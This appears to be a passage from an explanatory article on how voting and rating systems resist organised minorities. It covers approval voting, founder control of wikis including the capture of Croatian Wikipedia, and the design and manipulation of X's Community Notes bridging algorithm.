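The ballot now has six finalists, so followers who all name the same five works can't fill it. In the later data that *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020) examined, the six finalists were always among the seven works with the most nominations. This fits the designers' aim that the rule should give nearly the same results as a plain count when nobody organises a slate.

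### When there is only one winner

Proportional rules divide places between groups, which is impossible when there is only one place. If the Hugo example had one finalist, E Pluribus Hugo would choose a slate work, because 200 ballots name it and only 150 name A. *Proportional Approval Method using Squared loads, Approval removal and Coin-flip approval transformation* (2016) proposes a proportional method that becomes plain approval voting when there is one winner.

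A series of votes offers a way round this. Suppose a site adopts one proposal a week, the five groups in the example keep the same preferences, and a person's vote counts for 1/(k + 1) after their side has won k times. The slate wins the first week with 200 votes. In the second week its votes count for only 100, so A wins with 150. B wins the third week, C the fourth and the slate the fifth. The slate wins two of the five weeks, the same share as under E Pluribus Hugo. But this works only if people keep voting from the same accounts, because a new account would start at full weight. Voters would also have a reason not to support a proposal that was going to win anyway, to keep their weight for later votes.

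For a one-off vote, the best protection is a way to reject the leader. The slate work in the example has the support of 20% of the voters, so it would fail if it needed half. A run-off against A would also let the other 800 voters unite. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) pursues a related idea, in which the winner must have the approval of at least one member of every large enough group whose members approve enough of the options. That would probably not help the 800 Hugo voters, who each approved five of more than 200 works.

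### Founders who stay in charge of wikis

Some minorities gain control by arriving early and staying. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed that as an organisation grows, a small group of early members monopolises power, and that group's interests drift away from those of the other members. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". Shaw and Hill (2014) tested it in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* on 683 wikis, websites that their users write and edit together.

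Shaw and Hill studied the most active 1% of wikis on Wikia, a hosting company, using records from 2004 to April 2010. They compared the wikis week by week, allowing for age, activity and the number of existing administrators, who can delete pages and block users. When a wiki had 2.7 times as many contributors, its odds of appointing a new administrator in a given week were 19% lower. That works out at about 38% lower for a wiki with ten times as many contributors.

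As wikis grew, administrators made a larger share of the edits to policy discussion pages and undid more edits by experienced contributors. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, appointed no administrators after late 2005, although its contributors and edits kept increasing until 2010.

The direction of these results is clearer than their importance. For a typical wiki, the estimated changes in administrators' editing were fractions of an edit per week. An administrator who undoes an experienced member's edit may be correcting a mistake, and on some wikis members who aren't administrators do much of the governing. Shaw and Hill also noted that some wikis looked more democratic than others.

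From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators ran Croatian Wikipedia and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. They undid the work of editors who disagreed, and blocked or banned some of them. From 2017 to 2020, the site's article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". Volunteer editors were largely responsible for removing many of the administrators by 2020.

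Serbian Wikipedia has a similar language to Croatian Wikipedia and faced similar threats, but it largely escaped capture. Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed members of both communities and found that the Croatian site was a more attractive target, had been less open early on to new people in positions of authority, and relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that a community should appoint people from different circles and write down its rules before anyone tries to take it over.

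The successful game communities with strong administrators suggest that concentrated power doesn't always do harm. But *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2018) studied Minecraft servers, where players can easily leave a bad administrator for another server. People who wanted a Croatian encyclopedia had fewer alternatives. The shared Serbo-Croatian edition averaged about 40 active editors a month, compared with 181 on the Croatian one.

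### Agreement across opposed groups

Another defence against organised groups is to require support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, does this. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system models each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

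μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is high when the two match. i_n is the note's general helpfulness, the part of its support that shared viewpoints and generous raters don't explain. Raters are not asked about their politics. The system estimates these numbers by finding the values that best fit millions of past ratings, and people who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoints.

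X's core rule publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some other conditions are met. The table shows a simplified version with μ at 0.17 and two groups of equally generous raters, at viewpoints +1 and −1. In this version, the model fits i_n as the average of the two groups' ratings minus 0.17, and f_n as half the difference between their ratings.

| | Group at +1 | Group at −1 | All ratings | i_n | f_n |
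|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 95 of 100 helpful | 1 of 20 helpful | 80% helpful | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Note 2 | 75 of 100 helpful | 15 of 20 helpful | 75% helpful | 0.58 | 0 |

Note 1 has more support in total, but only Note 2 passes. Another thousand supporters from the first group would hardly help Note 1, because the model would attribute their votes to their viewpoint. This rule makes slates much less effective, since they rely on numbers.

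It also gives a minority almost a veto. If 90% of 800 raters on one side find a note helpful and 20% of 200 raters on the other side do, i_n is 0.38 and the note fails despite 76% support overall. That may be acceptable for notes, where failure leaves the post unchanged, but a true note that annoys one side can stay hidden. The method needs a record of people's past votes, so it could not have sorted the Hacker News visitors who voted on OpenChaos for the first time.

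### Notes that wait for ratings

Most notes never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X was showing 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written up to January 2025, while 88.1% were waiting for more ratings. Between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670 of 857,256 notes, or about 11%. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, reported publishing about 6%.

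Part of the reason is a safeguard against judging notes on very few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that the model in effect adds about nine ratings of zero to each note. After k ratings, a note whose score would otherwise be r gets

i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

Note 2 in the example, with r = 0.58, would therefore need 20 ratings to reach 0.40. A note with r = 0.5 would need 36.

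Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that met the core rule's other conditions. A third would pass if they kept getting equally good ratings, but most had stopped getting any. Among those at least 180 days old, 69% had received no ratings from established raters after the third day.

Delay also limits what notes can achieve. Studies cited by Laprevotte found that a note reduces sharing of a misleading post by 45–62%, but that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of the post's engagement. The average delay was about 26 hours. Since July 2025, X has let people submit AI-written notes, which increases the number of notes, but human users still have to rate them.

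### Manipulating notes

An organised group can also use the requirement for broad agreement to keep Community Notes hidden. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings, so that they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, the system missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. When notes got as few ratings as they do on X, it missed more than 40% in most tests, even though all the raters were honest.

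The researchers then made some raters mark down helpful notes from one side. When these raters made up about 20% of all raters, the system published none of the helpful notes they targeted, and notes from the other side were unaffected. If raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% could suppress nearly all of the targeted notes. X's code removes raters who often disagree with the system's final decisions, but a large enough group changes those decisions and so escapes removal.

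Five percent of X's raters would be more than 50,000 people. But the simulation spread the hostile raters over notes at random, and a real group could concentrate on a few. Half of the notes X published in Laprevotte's data had 57 ratings or fewer, and about 11 people would make up 20% of the raters on a note with 57 ratings.

Coordinated raters might also get a weak note published by faking support from opposed groups. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the lower-scoring notes above the threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other protections, such as its detection of groups that rate together. X has since added further defences based on their work.

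Protecting notes from suppression can make it easier to get bad ones published. Laprevotte proposed also publishing any note whose ratings were at least as strong as those of five notes X had already published, on eight measures of support and opposition from both sides. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes, and it published the notes that both methods accepted a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Randomly chosen raters found the extra notes nearly as helpful as those that only X's method published (85.8% against 86.5%). In tests of manipulation, a single established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%.
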